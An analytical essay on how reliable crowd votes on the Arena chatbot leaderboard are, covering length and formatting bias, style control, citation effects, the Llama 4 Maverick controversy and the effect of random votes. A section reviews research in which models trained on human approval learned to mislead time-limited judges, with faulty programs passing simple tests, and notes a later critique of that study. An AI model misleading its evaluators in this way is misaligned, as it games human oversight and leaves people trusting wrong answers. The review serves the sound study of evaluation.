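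A company with few chat users would be at a disadvantage even if its models were just as good. Arena corrects for this by comparing battles in which a model comes from the same company as the earlier replies with battles in which it doesn't. Arena attributes the average difference to the shared company, so it doesn't count toward the model's score.

Arena had seen signs of the problem a year earlier. A redesign in May 2025 let users continue a conversation with two new models after voting, with the winning answer kept as context. Arena found that Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in opening rounds, but the drop was smaller when the previous winning answer also came from a Gemini model. OpenAI's models sometimes did better and sometimes worse when the previous winning answer came from an OpenAI model.

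These findings don't explain why a model does better when it comes from the same company as the earlier one. A model may be better at continuing work in a style close to its own, which would make the later answer better for that conversation. The user may also like that style, having chosen the earlier model or voted for its answer, or may find the familiar tone reassuring. Careful readers could show the first two effects as strongly as careless ones, so this advantage is weaker evidence of inattention than a preference for the answer on the left.

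The mixed results from 2025 also raise a doubt about the correction. Arena describes a single term for sharing a company, which would give every company's models the same adjustment. If the real advantage is large for Gemini models and close to zero for OpenAI's, an average adjustment would be too small for Gemini models and too large for OpenAI's.

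## The pull of longer and better formatted answers

A voter can see at a glance which of two answers is longer and which has more headings and bold type. By 2024 the researchers who ran Arena suspected that these cues were affecting the ranking. OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked level with much larger models, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation among users suggested. In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced style control to correct for length and formatting.

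### How style control works

The correction uses four measurements of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For each one, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their total:

length difference = (left length − right length) / (left length + right length)

Dividing the difference between two answers by their total makes the measure relative. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 (20/60) when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 (20/1,020) when they have 520 and 500. Oddly, when the same rule is applied to formatting, one header against none and ten headers against none both give 1, the highest possible value.

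LMSYS then normalizes the numbers so that the four effects can be compared. The post doesn't spell out the method, but the usual one is to subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. A normalized value of 1 then means a difference of fairly ordinary size. These values join the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(left score − right score + a × length + b × lists + c × headers + d × bold)))

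The computer estimates a, b, c and d together with the models' scores. It can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt. If models win more often than usual in battles where they write more than usual, the extra wins count toward the length coefficient, a. If each model had its own fixed answer length, the votes would hardly show whether people liked a model's answers or just their length.

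LMSYS fitted the formula with all four terms, with formatting alone and with length alone:

| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect on votes. The formatting coefficients are larger when the analysis leaves out length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists and bold type.

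If two equally good models format their answers alike, but one writes 400 words and the other 200, the length difference is (400 − 200)/(400 + 200), or 0.33. LMSYS doesn't give the standard deviation, but if it is also 0.33, the normalized value is 1 and the longer answer wins 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 56%, of the battles. That is a 43-point lead on the Arena scale, larger than the gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. With style control, the formula attributes this lead to length and gives both models the same score.

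The 43-point figure depends on the assumed standard deviation. It would be 29 points if that were 0.5 and 58 points if it were 0.25.

The correction changed the ranking noticeably. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank, which is why several start in sixth place:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
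| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |

Both small models fell, and both Claude models rose. Formatting moved GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus further than length did, even though length has the larger coefficient. A model's rank depends on its own style as well as on the coefficient, so a modest effect can matter for a model that uses far more or far fewer lists than its rivals. ChatGPT-4o stayed first throughout, so its lead didn't depend on what these four terms control for.

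### From an option to the standard ranking

Arena at first offered the corrected ranking alongside the ordinary one, and readers still had to turn it on in early April 2025. It had evidently become the default by late August, because on 26 August Arena made an exception for search chatbots, returning their ranking to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores after noticing that style affected votes differently there. The default probably changed between April and July, since Arena has logged its changes of method since July 2025 and the log doesn't include this one.

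The corrected version was still the text ranking's default in October 2026, according to the model directory LLM Reference. Late that month, it gave Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527.5 points, almost exactly the score that put the model first in November. The scores readers now see therefore appear to include the correction. Arena has also published an archive of past rankings for ten arenas, including versions with and without style control for four of them.

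In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tested an extended version that also accounted for emoji count and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the tone of the chatbots' side of each conversation on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. The length coefficient hardly changed, at 0.238, and the emoji coefficient was practically zero, at −0.004.

The regression found no separate benefit from adding emojis, which runs against a common complaint. Surge AI, for example, lists emojis among the easiest ways to climb the ranking. Emojis may still accompany something that voters like, such as a cheerful tone.

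In the raw results, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But better models may also be friendlier, and these win rates don't account for that. In the regression, which accounts for the models, length and formatting, no tone had a coefficient larger than 0.043 in either direction. In the raw results, very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some of these users had asked to be insulted and voted for the answer that did it properly. If so, they had read enough of the answers to tell whether they got what they asked for.

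LMArena said it would soon add the extended version to every category. That change doesn't appear in its log up to late October 2026, so the standard correction apparently still doesn't cover emojis and tone.

### Why longer answers win

A length coefficient can't show whether voters are careless. Voters who barely read the answers may take length as a sign of effort. Others may read both answers and prefer the fuller one, as a student revising for a biology exam might. Longer answers may also be better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where setting out the steps can make an answer longer and more likely to be right.

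Failed answers probably also add to the apparent preference for length, because refusals and answers that break off halfway are usually short and usually lose. Some of that preference may be a dislike of getting no answer. LMSYS said the formula could include words associated with refusals, but left them out of the first version. Without such a term, style control attributes part of a refusing model's losses to short answers and gives the model back points it deserved to lose.

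An effect of this size takes little inattention to explain. In the example of the two equal models, about 12% of voters always picking the longer answer would be enough for it to win 56% of the battles. The true share of such voters could be zero if careful readers prefer fuller answers.

One way to separate these explanations is to look at voters who should be better judges. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a rival ranking whose voters must verify their identity and may hold only one account. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), 89% of these voters had a college degree and more than half had an advanced or professional one. An answer 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) longer than its opponent still won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

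These are raw win rates, so they partly reflect which models write at length. When Scale AI controlled for length alone, Google's wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Higher education evidently doesn't stop voters from favoring long answers. But higher education isn't the same as knowing the subject of a particular question, and most of the questions were conversational and fairly easy. Specialists judging answers in their own field would be a better test.

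Style also affected votes on hard prompts in the LMSYS data, even though somebody with a difficult problem has more reason to read closely. GPT-4o mini ranked higher on hard prompts than overall before the correction for style, and the correction then lowered it seven places on hard prompts, compared with five overall. A strong style effect on hard prompts could still come from careful voters. A hard question often needs a longer answer and is also harder to check, so voters who are trying their best may rely on length and layout because they can't judge the substance.

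Some evidence suggests that voters notice substance when a question is difficult. Scale AI compared versions of the same Claude models with and without extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The thinking versions did better on harder prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. If voters had responded only to how thorough an answer looked, the difficulty of the prompt should have mattered less.

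In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which it selects for specificity and depth of reasoning. They make up 5.5% of all prompts, compared with about a third for its "hard" category, and Arena reports that they separate the models more sharply. This could be because people with expert questions vote more carefully, but harder questions also produce bigger differences between good and bad answers, which voters might notice even with ordinary care.

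Scale AI's figures also show how correcting for bias can remove credit for real quality. Its voters favored answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggested that people associate a wait with deeper thought, but acknowledged that something it hadn't measured might explain the pattern. A thinking model takes longer partly because it spends time working on the problem. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh. If the extra work had improved its answers, part of that drop penalized the model for giving better answers.

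Formatting raises a similar difficulty. Answers from OpenAI's o3 often reached Scale AI's site without the symbols that produce headings and lists, so voters saw plain text. Controlling for formatting alone lifted o3 from ninth place to fifth. A user may reasonably prefer long instructions in numbered steps to the same words in one block, because the steps are easier to follow. If readable layout is part of a good answer, the correction should remove less of o3's disadvantage.

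An experiment that separates length from information would give clearer evidence. Researchers could take one answer and write two longer versions, a padded one that repeats its points without adding information and a fuller one that adds correct, relevant facts. They would show voters two of the three versions, randomize which side each appears on, and time the votes. If the padded version beat the original, particularly among fast voters, that would point to inattention. If careful readers rejected the padding but chose the fuller version, they would be favoring longer answers for the added information.

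LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Eight months later LMArena still described its analysis as observational, and the log of changes since July 2025 records no such trial. The closest equivalent is the accidental experiment on the French site compar:IA, which changed how answers appeared on screen but not their length.

Length and formatting affect votes, including those of well-educated people, but nobody has yet established how much of the effect would disappear if every voter read both answers to the end.

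### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed what a company could gain from a model tuned to please voters. In its announcement, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 on Arena. It credited the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

The experimental version ranked second without style control and fifth with it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). After users complained that the model performed differently elsewhere, Arena released more than 2,000 of its battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In them, the model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. Surge AI cites the model's reply to someone who asked the time, which listed several options in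 bullet points without answering the question.

Arena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The thirty-place gap somewhat overstates the difference between the two versions, because neighboring models often had very close scores. The Decoder also noted that some older models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a low rank did not prove that a model was poor.

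The gap is good evidence that voters liked the chat-tuned version much better, and they still liked it after the complaints. LMArena later released 140,000 votes cast after the complaints, between 17 April and 25 July 2025. In an uncorrected ranking of those votes, included as an example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the experimental version was still in the top ten, just behind Grok 3 and just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

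It is harder to tell whether those voters were careless. The two versions may have differed in accuracy, helpfulness or willingness to answer as well as in style, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of style. Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so length and formatting, as Arena measures them, don't explain most of the gap to 32nd place. Tone may explain some of the rest, since the model also dropped when LMArena added tone and emojis to the correction. Some voters may simply have enjoyed a chatty answer to a casual question.

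Meta caused the mismatch between the advertised model and the public one, and it has no bearing on how people vote. Arena said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that the advertised version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Voters in a blind comparison could not have known that the model they were judging would never be released to the public.

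*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study discussed in Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the top scorer from so many can raise a score through luck alone, even if every voter reads every word. If 27 variants were equally good and each had about 1,000 votes, the highest would typically score about 20 points above its true level until new votes corrected it.

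Arena promised to tighten its policy. The 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. It also marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the public release.

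These rules would catch a repeat of the Maverick submission, but they don't stop a company from tuning a model to voters' tastes. Companies are still allowed to test several variants privately, and Meta would have met the identity requirement if it had released the same model that gave Arena's voters long, emoji-filled answers.

### Whether statistics can make up for careless reading

Arena bases its case for a statistical correction on the view that style is a legitimate part of what people want. When LMSYS introduced style control, it wrote, "It's not just what you say, but how you say it." LMArena has since described its aim as breaking preference down into components such as tone, helpfulness and formatting. On this view, the site can keep every vote without deciding which were bad, estimate how much each component contributed, and let readers choose between a ranking that includes the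 effect of style and one that removes it.

LMArena has also published the code for the style-controlled ranking, and anyone can run it on the votes the company has released. The method works even when voters can't explain their choices or don't know that length influenced them, which is an advantage over asking people for reasons. The early results were encouraging, since the correction moved two small models down the ranking and moved up Claude models that experienced users already rated highly.

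Arena's votes contain more than a reaction to length and formatting. If they didn't, removing that reaction would have left the models roughly level, but differences remained. In the Berkeley test, too, voters mostly preferred the same model as the experts. Surge AI calls such corrections "alchemy: conjuring rigorous evaluation out of garbage inputs", which goes too far as a description of all the votes. A correction for length can make the other information in them easier to see.

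The objection is much stronger when it concerns a particular fact that nobody checked. In the loan example, the wrong answer was the longer one, so under style control a vote for it would be less surprising and have less influence on the scores. The vote's influence would be reduced by the same amount if the longer answer had been correct and the voter had worked through the calculation. If two models are equally rated, then with the coefficient from the worked example, a vote for the longer answer counts for 0.44 and a vote for the shorter one counts for 0.56, whether or not the voter read either answer.

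Now suppose that both loan answers have the same length and layout, but one gives the wrong monthly payment. All four style terms are zero, so the regression has no style difference to adjust for. If voters don't check the figure, they split about evenly, and an accurate model and an inaccurate one would get the same score from such battles, however many votes Arena collected.

In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke suggests why even people who would do this checking elsewhere may skip it on Arena. Someone comparing two answers only to decide which is better can easily fall for length and a friendly tone, whereas someone trying to repair a program finds out whether the advice works and will tend to prefer the model that gets the job done fastest. Goedecke argues that this is why Claude Sonnet was popular with users for most of 2024 while doing poorly in the ranking.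 Style control moved the ranking closer to those users' opinion by discounting length and formatting, but it used no record of whether the advice had worked.

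## Votes on answers the voter cannot check

Voters who read both answers carefully may still be unable to tell which is right. This can happen to a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets conflicting replies, or to a student who asks for a proof beyond their level.

Voters can check other answers, but doing so takes time. Opening a dozen links, for example, takes longer than most people would spend on an unpaid vote. The best data on how people vote in that situation come from Arena's section for chatbots that search the web.

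### Citations in search answers

Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations from this section between 18 March and 8 May 2025. The users came from 136 countries and voted in 12,652 of the conversations, or about half. The answers had clickable citations next to their claims. To see how citations affected the votes, the researchers added citation terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, as style control does for length and formatting.

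Answers with more citations won more often, but they may have been better researched. To find out, Miroyan and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. They took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request, collected more than 20,000 web pages, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to compare each claim with the page cited for it. For example, if an answer gives a laptop's battery life as 12 hours, a page with the same figure supports the claim, a page that gives 8 hours contradicts it, and a page about the laptop's screen is irrelevant.

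The last column converts each coefficient into a win rate for an answer that is one standard deviation ahead on that feature, when the two models are equally good:

| Feature | Coefficient | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | – |

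Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as sound ones. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two and may be swayed by the mere presence of citations.

The first half of that conclusion goes further than the sample allows. The researchers chart their confidence intervals without giving the figures, but the width can be estimated. For a normalized feature, the margin of error is at least about 4 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The check covered about 780 conversations, so the margin is at least 0.14 either way. The coefficient for irrelevant citations could therefore be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.41. Even the low end is above zero and would mean winning 53% of battles. But the results are also consistent with sound citations having twice the effect of irrelevant ones. The sample may also have contained too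 few contradicting citations to show an effect.

Part of the 0.27 may also reflect the usual preference for longer answers, which make more claims and have room for more citations, good and bad. Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length when they recalculated the models' scores, but they don't mention doing so when they estimated the effect of irrelevant citations. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were loosely related to the claim, and a voter could reasonably have found them useful. The researchers describe the analysis as correlational and leave the question of cause to future work.

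If voters did reward unsupported citations, it is unclear whether they couldn't check them or didn't try. Answers to requests for recommendations had 6.9 citations on average, so checking every citation in two answers meant opening about 14 pages. At half a minute per page, that would take seven minutes, on top of reading the answers. But checking one or two links would have been quick, and Miroyan and colleagues don't report how many users clicked on any.

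The number of citations affected votes most on requests for analysis, such as weighing the pros and cons of nuclear energy, and had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance, such as help with a technical problem. People can try practical advice, or at least imagine following it, but they can't test an analysis that way. Voters may therefore rely on citations most when they have few other ways to judge an answer. This is only one possible explanation, since nobody recorded whether users tried the advice before voting.

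Voters responded to more than the number of links. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited fewer sources than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but won 67% of its battles, compared with 50% for Flash. Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in Arena's ordinary chat section, and hid the citations. On factual questions, users still preferred the version with search. Something in the text must have swayed them, which may have been better information or just more exact-looking dates and figures.

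Accuracy on simple facts explains little of the search ranking. Ten of the models answered 500 short questions with known answers, and each got between 89% and 93% right. Their win rates with voters ranged from 29% to 67%. The least popular, a small version of GPT-4o, scored 91.2%, while the most popular scored 90.6%. The votes could still be right, because most people in the search section wanted more than a single fact.

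Arena could adjust its scores for the number of citations, as it did for length. But unless it also checked the cited pages, it would discount an answer with seven sound sources as much as one with seven useless ones.

### Code the voter can run

Computer programs are easier to check in one respect, because the voter can try them. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site that builds on Arena's design and runs the code the two models write. Users can click the buttons on a web page, play a game or edit the code before they vote. The site shows both results at the same time, so a model gains no advantage from being faster.

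The site collected 14,123 conversations in five months. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, all from conversations of at least two turns in which the code had run. Two programmers with more than five years' experience re-judged 470 of the battles blind. They had to run all the code and had up to ten minutes for each verdict. One agreed with the original voters in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%, and they agreed with each other in 83.2%.

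The voters therefore also agreed with the experts 83.2% of the time on average. Applied to these figures, the formula used for the Berkeley test gives an estimate of zero random votes, compared with about a fifth in that test, although with a sample of 470 the true share could be perhaps a tenth. The agreement reflects more than a shared preference for the stronger model. Zhuo and colleagues also report kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.61 and 0.72 between voters and experts, and 0.67 between the experts.

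The running code may not be the only reason for this, because the voters were different too. The researchers recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, gave them detailed guidelines and required them to hold longer conversations. The site had visitors from only a little over 500 internet addresses, so these volunteers may well have cast a large share of the 4,731 votes.

A fair test would show the same people the same pairs of programs, first as text and then running. Zhuo and colleagues did this only with AI judges. They asked 15 models to predict the human votes, with and without the results of running the code, and 13 predicted better with the results. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The largest gains came in diagrams and games, where the output is visual. Since the human voters had watched the programs run, the improvement suggests that what they saw influenced their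 votes, but it doesn't show how they would have voted without seeing the programs run.

Most people also tried the programs only briefly. In 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, the user spent 30 seconds or less interacting with the result, and in only 5.5% more than two minutes. Half a minute is often enough to find a button that doesn't work. In one session, a user tested an event-planning page by choosing a date, adding a video link and creating a trial event, then told the models that the page looked boring and asked for more emojis. The test showed that the form worked, which is hard to tell from the code, but it would not have revealed whether the page exposed the guests' email addresses.

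Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks with software tools, on users' behavior as well as their votes. For instance, downloading a finished file counts as a good sign, and asking for another attempt counts as a bad one. But a user can download a spreadsheet without noticing that a formula in it is wrong. Until September, another signal measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to score.

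### Judging under a time limit

People who test a program by running it see only how it handles the inputs they try. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train a model to win such people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of answers, build a second model that predicts those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters miss certain errors, this process doesn't teach the chatbot to avoid them.

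In one task, the model picked one of two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, for example $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task.

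Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after training them to win people's approval. For the reading task, they trained one version on votes from Arena and another on people's ratings of similar arguments. For the programming task, they imitated a hurried human judge by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and training signal | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
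|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, the judges approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the second reading test, the judges did worse than chance.

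The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's answers as the earlier model's. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The earlier model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while the trained model's faulty programs could pass all three to five.

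Later work has badly weakened the finding about training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the original code. The software had cut off some of the text that the models needed, so they could learn little except how to persuade. In the programming task, it had cut short about 35% of the prompts. Chandna and colleagues reran only one experiment, the reading task with Arena votes. The misleading behavior disappeared when they used a newer model and a few more realistic settings. When they also fixed the bugs, the result reversed and training greatly improved accuracy. In a forum version of the critique, they add that they don't dispute the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

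Their criticism is mainly about how the models learned, rather than how well people judged the answers. Even before the approval training, paid and motivated judges accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 16 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The judges had time to read about a fifth of that. An Arena voter has no time limit, but someone who asks what a long contract says about termination may be asking because they don't want to read it in full.

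Other studies suggest the general worry is still reasonable. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were better than paid human persuaders at steering people to wrong answers. The researchers had assigned the models that task, which nobody does in an ordinary battle, but the result shows how easily people can accept a wrong answer when a model argues for it well.

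### Whether models outgrow their voters

Goedecke argues that the problem gets worse as models improve. People could easily tell that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, because the older model gave confused answers more often and failed at problems they could follow. Once a model's answers draw on more knowledge than the voter has, the voter wouldn't catch most of its remaining mistakes. An answer that seems odd may then be nonsense or a point the voter hasn't understood. Goedecke thinks models reached this stage at about the level of GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

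Goedecke gives the example of asking Arena about the policies of Lord Cornwallis, a British governor in India. The two long answers broadly agreed but differed in emphasis. One stressed that Cornwallis wanted a class of Indian landowners who would secure British control of the countryside, while the other stressed that he wanted to keep Indians from gaining direct influence over the administration. Goedecke could not tell which answer was better.

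The example doesn't quite prove Goedecke's point. If both accounts are sound, historians of the period might disagree about which deserves more emphasis, and a vote for either would be arbitrary however much the voter knew. To support his argument, he needs cases in which an expert would see a clear difference that an ordinary voter would miss. The medicines question could be one, if one reply had left out a dangerous interaction.

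One reply to Goedecke is that people often ask about subjects they know. An accountant can put a tax question to two chatbots and spot the one that gets the rules wrong, even if both would give better answers than the accountant on every other subject. Together, many such voters could judge models that none of them could judge alone. But many people use a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and Arena doesn't record which voters knew it. The reply is probably weakest for Arena's search section, where people go to find things out.

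Comparing answers is also easier than producing one. In the loan example, a voter who sees $193.33 and $216.67 knows that at least one figure is wrong and where to look. Sixty payments of $216.67 come to $13,000. The $3,000 in interest is 6% of the full $10,000 for each of the five years. A voter who couldn't work out the right payment might still notice that this calculation charges interest on money the borrower has already repaid. The judges in the reading task had no second argument to compare, so they may have done worse than Arena voters would.

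This advantage disappears when both answers contain the same mistake. Spotting a disagreement also does not always help the voter settle it. If two replies about the medicines contradict each other, the patient will know that one is wrong but not which.

Arena's own response has been to separate out the harder questions. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024), in *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, presented a first version in May 2024, and the stricter Expert category followed in November 2025. If no voter could tell strong models apart, this category should show only small gaps between them. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on general and expert prompts, using votes up to 1 December 2025 and correcting for style. Two of the leading models came out like this:

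| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

On general prompts, the two would have split their battles almost evenly. Claude's 105-point lead on expert prompts means it would win about 65% of battles there. Thinking models also tended to do better on expert prompts. Their median score was 15 points higher than on general prompts, while the median for other models was 9 points lower. There were exceptions, including Claude Opus 4.5, which gained more without extended thinking than with it.

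These results count against the strong form of Goedecke's claim. Both models were much more capable than GPT-4, yet voters who asked difficult questions still clearly preferred one of them. Length and formatting are unlikely to explain the gap, because the scores are already adjusted for them. LMArena attributes the gap to experts' higher standards, but a confident tone or fluent use of technical terms, which the scores are not adjusted for, could also have won votes.

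It is also unclear whether these voters are experts. LMArena describes the category as the hardest prompts from expert users, but it selects prompts by their content and does not check users' qualifications. A student who pastes in a graduate physics problem can produce an expert prompt without being able to judge the solution. The occupational rankings that LMArena launched at the same time have the same problem. The medicine and healthcare ranking can include a question about a rare drug interaction whether it comes from a doctor or from a patient taking the drugs.

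Specialists could settle much of this by re-judging a sample of expert battles in their own fields, with time to look things up, as the Berkeley students did for ordinary ones. Arena does not appear to have published such a test.

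## What random votes do to a ranking

Voters who can't or don't bother to check two answers may choose more or less at random. A ranking can withstand a surprising number of random votes because they favor no particular model. They distort it most where two models are nearly equal, and it is hard to find out who cast them.

### Apathetic, arbitrary and adversarial votes

Zhao and colleagues sort bad votes into apathetic, arbitrary and adversarial ones. Apathetic voters have no reason to care about the result and click at random. Arbitrary votes come from people who do their best but see little difference in quality between the answers, such as two sensible lists of ways to improve public transportation. Adversarial voters want a certain model to win and vote for it regardless of the answers.

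Zhao and colleagues treat apathetic voters as choosing at random. This describes some careless votes but leaves out many others, since a careless voter may instead go by length or bold type. Their scheme also doesn't cover the person in the loan example who read both answers closely but couldn't work out the payment, because that person cared about the result and one answer was better.

In Zhao and colleagues' diagram of the scheme, apathetic and arbitrary voters each have a 50% chance of choosing either answer, so their votes look the same in the data. Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes are useful information. If the leading models handle most everyday questions equally well, their scores should be close together, and arbitrary votes bring them together. But apathetic votes also bring scores together, even when one model is clearly better.

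### A test with random labels

To see how much apathetic voters could matter, Zhao and colleagues took a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models. They replaced 1%, 5% and then 10% of the votes with random ones, recalculated the ranking each time and followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
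| Llama-2-13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of votes were random, one model rose five places, another fell five and the third ended where it began. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a small share of poor votes can noticeably change a ranking.

The 10% is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues also treated the original votes as the truth, although some of them were presumably random already. If a fifth of the original votes were random, replacing a tenth of all the votes with random ones would raise the random share to 28%.

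Zhao and colleagues don't mention repeating the test with other random draws, so the table may show only one draw for each percentage. Llama-2-13B fell two places at 5% but stood five places above its original rank at 10%, which looks more like chance than a steady effect. A second draw could have moved the same models in the opposite direction.

The three models also had few votes. Together they appeared in less than 10% of the battles, or at most about 1,800 each on average. With that many battles, replacing a tenth of a model's votes with random ones would typically shift its score by up to 7 Arena points either way, while the ordinary margin of error is about 16 points. A new set of votes from equally careful people could therefore have moved these models at least as far as the random labels did. The original ranking may already reflect this noise, since it put the smaller Llama model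 18 places above the larger one.

The test shows that middle ranks based on a couple of thousand votes are unreliable. It is weaker evidence about a model with tens of thousands of votes, because the same share of random votes would cause much smaller chance movements.

### How coin flips change the scores

The average effect of random votes follows from a short calculation. Let p be the share of battles that model A would win if everybody voted carefully, and let r be the share of voters who flip a coin. The careful voters choose A with probability p and the others with probability one half, so:

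observed win rate = (1 − r) × p + r/2

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's advantage:

observed win rate − 1/2 = (1 − r) × (p − 1/2)

If 20% of votes are coin flips, A keeps 80% of its advantage over an even split. The Berkeley test pointed to a share of about that size, though with a wide margin of error. The win rates convert to Arena points as follows:

| True lead | Wins with careful voters | Wins with 20% coin flips | Apparent lead |
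|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 52.9% | 52.3% | 16 points |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 61.2% | 79 points |
| 200 points | 76.0% | 70.8% | 154 points |
| 400 points | 90.9% | 82.7% | 272 points |

Random votes shrink large leads by a greater proportion than small ones. If 20% of votes are coin flips, even a model that never lost a careful vote would win only 90% of its battles, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 points.

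Random votes don't change the expected order of the models. The better model's observed advantage is still positive, so it still wins more than half of the battles on average.

Random votes can reverse the order of two models if one model's battles contain a larger share of them. Suppose A would beat a certain opponent in 60% of careful votes and B would beat it in 58%. If 30% of the votes in A's battles are coin flips but only 10% in B's, A wins 57.0% and B wins 57.2%, so B looks slightly better. A difference that large in the share of random votes seems unlikely when Arena pairs models at random for the same visitors. It is more plausible between models tested at different times, or between models that appear mostly in battles that interrupt a chat and models that don't.

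Random votes also mean that more votes are needed to tell two models apart. If a fifth of votes are coin flips, the better model's advantage is only 0.8 times as large, while the chance variation in the results hardly changes when the models are close. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so Arena needs 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many votes to detect the difference. In November 2026 the top two models were 7 points apart. Detecting a true lead of that size from direct battles alone would take about 9,500 votes if all were careful, or 14,800 if a fifth were coin flips. If half were coin flips, it would take four times as many votes as if all were careful.

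Arena's text ranking has more than nine million votes, so it can stay reliable even if many of them are random. The rank of a newly added model with 1,000 votes is much more easily distorted.

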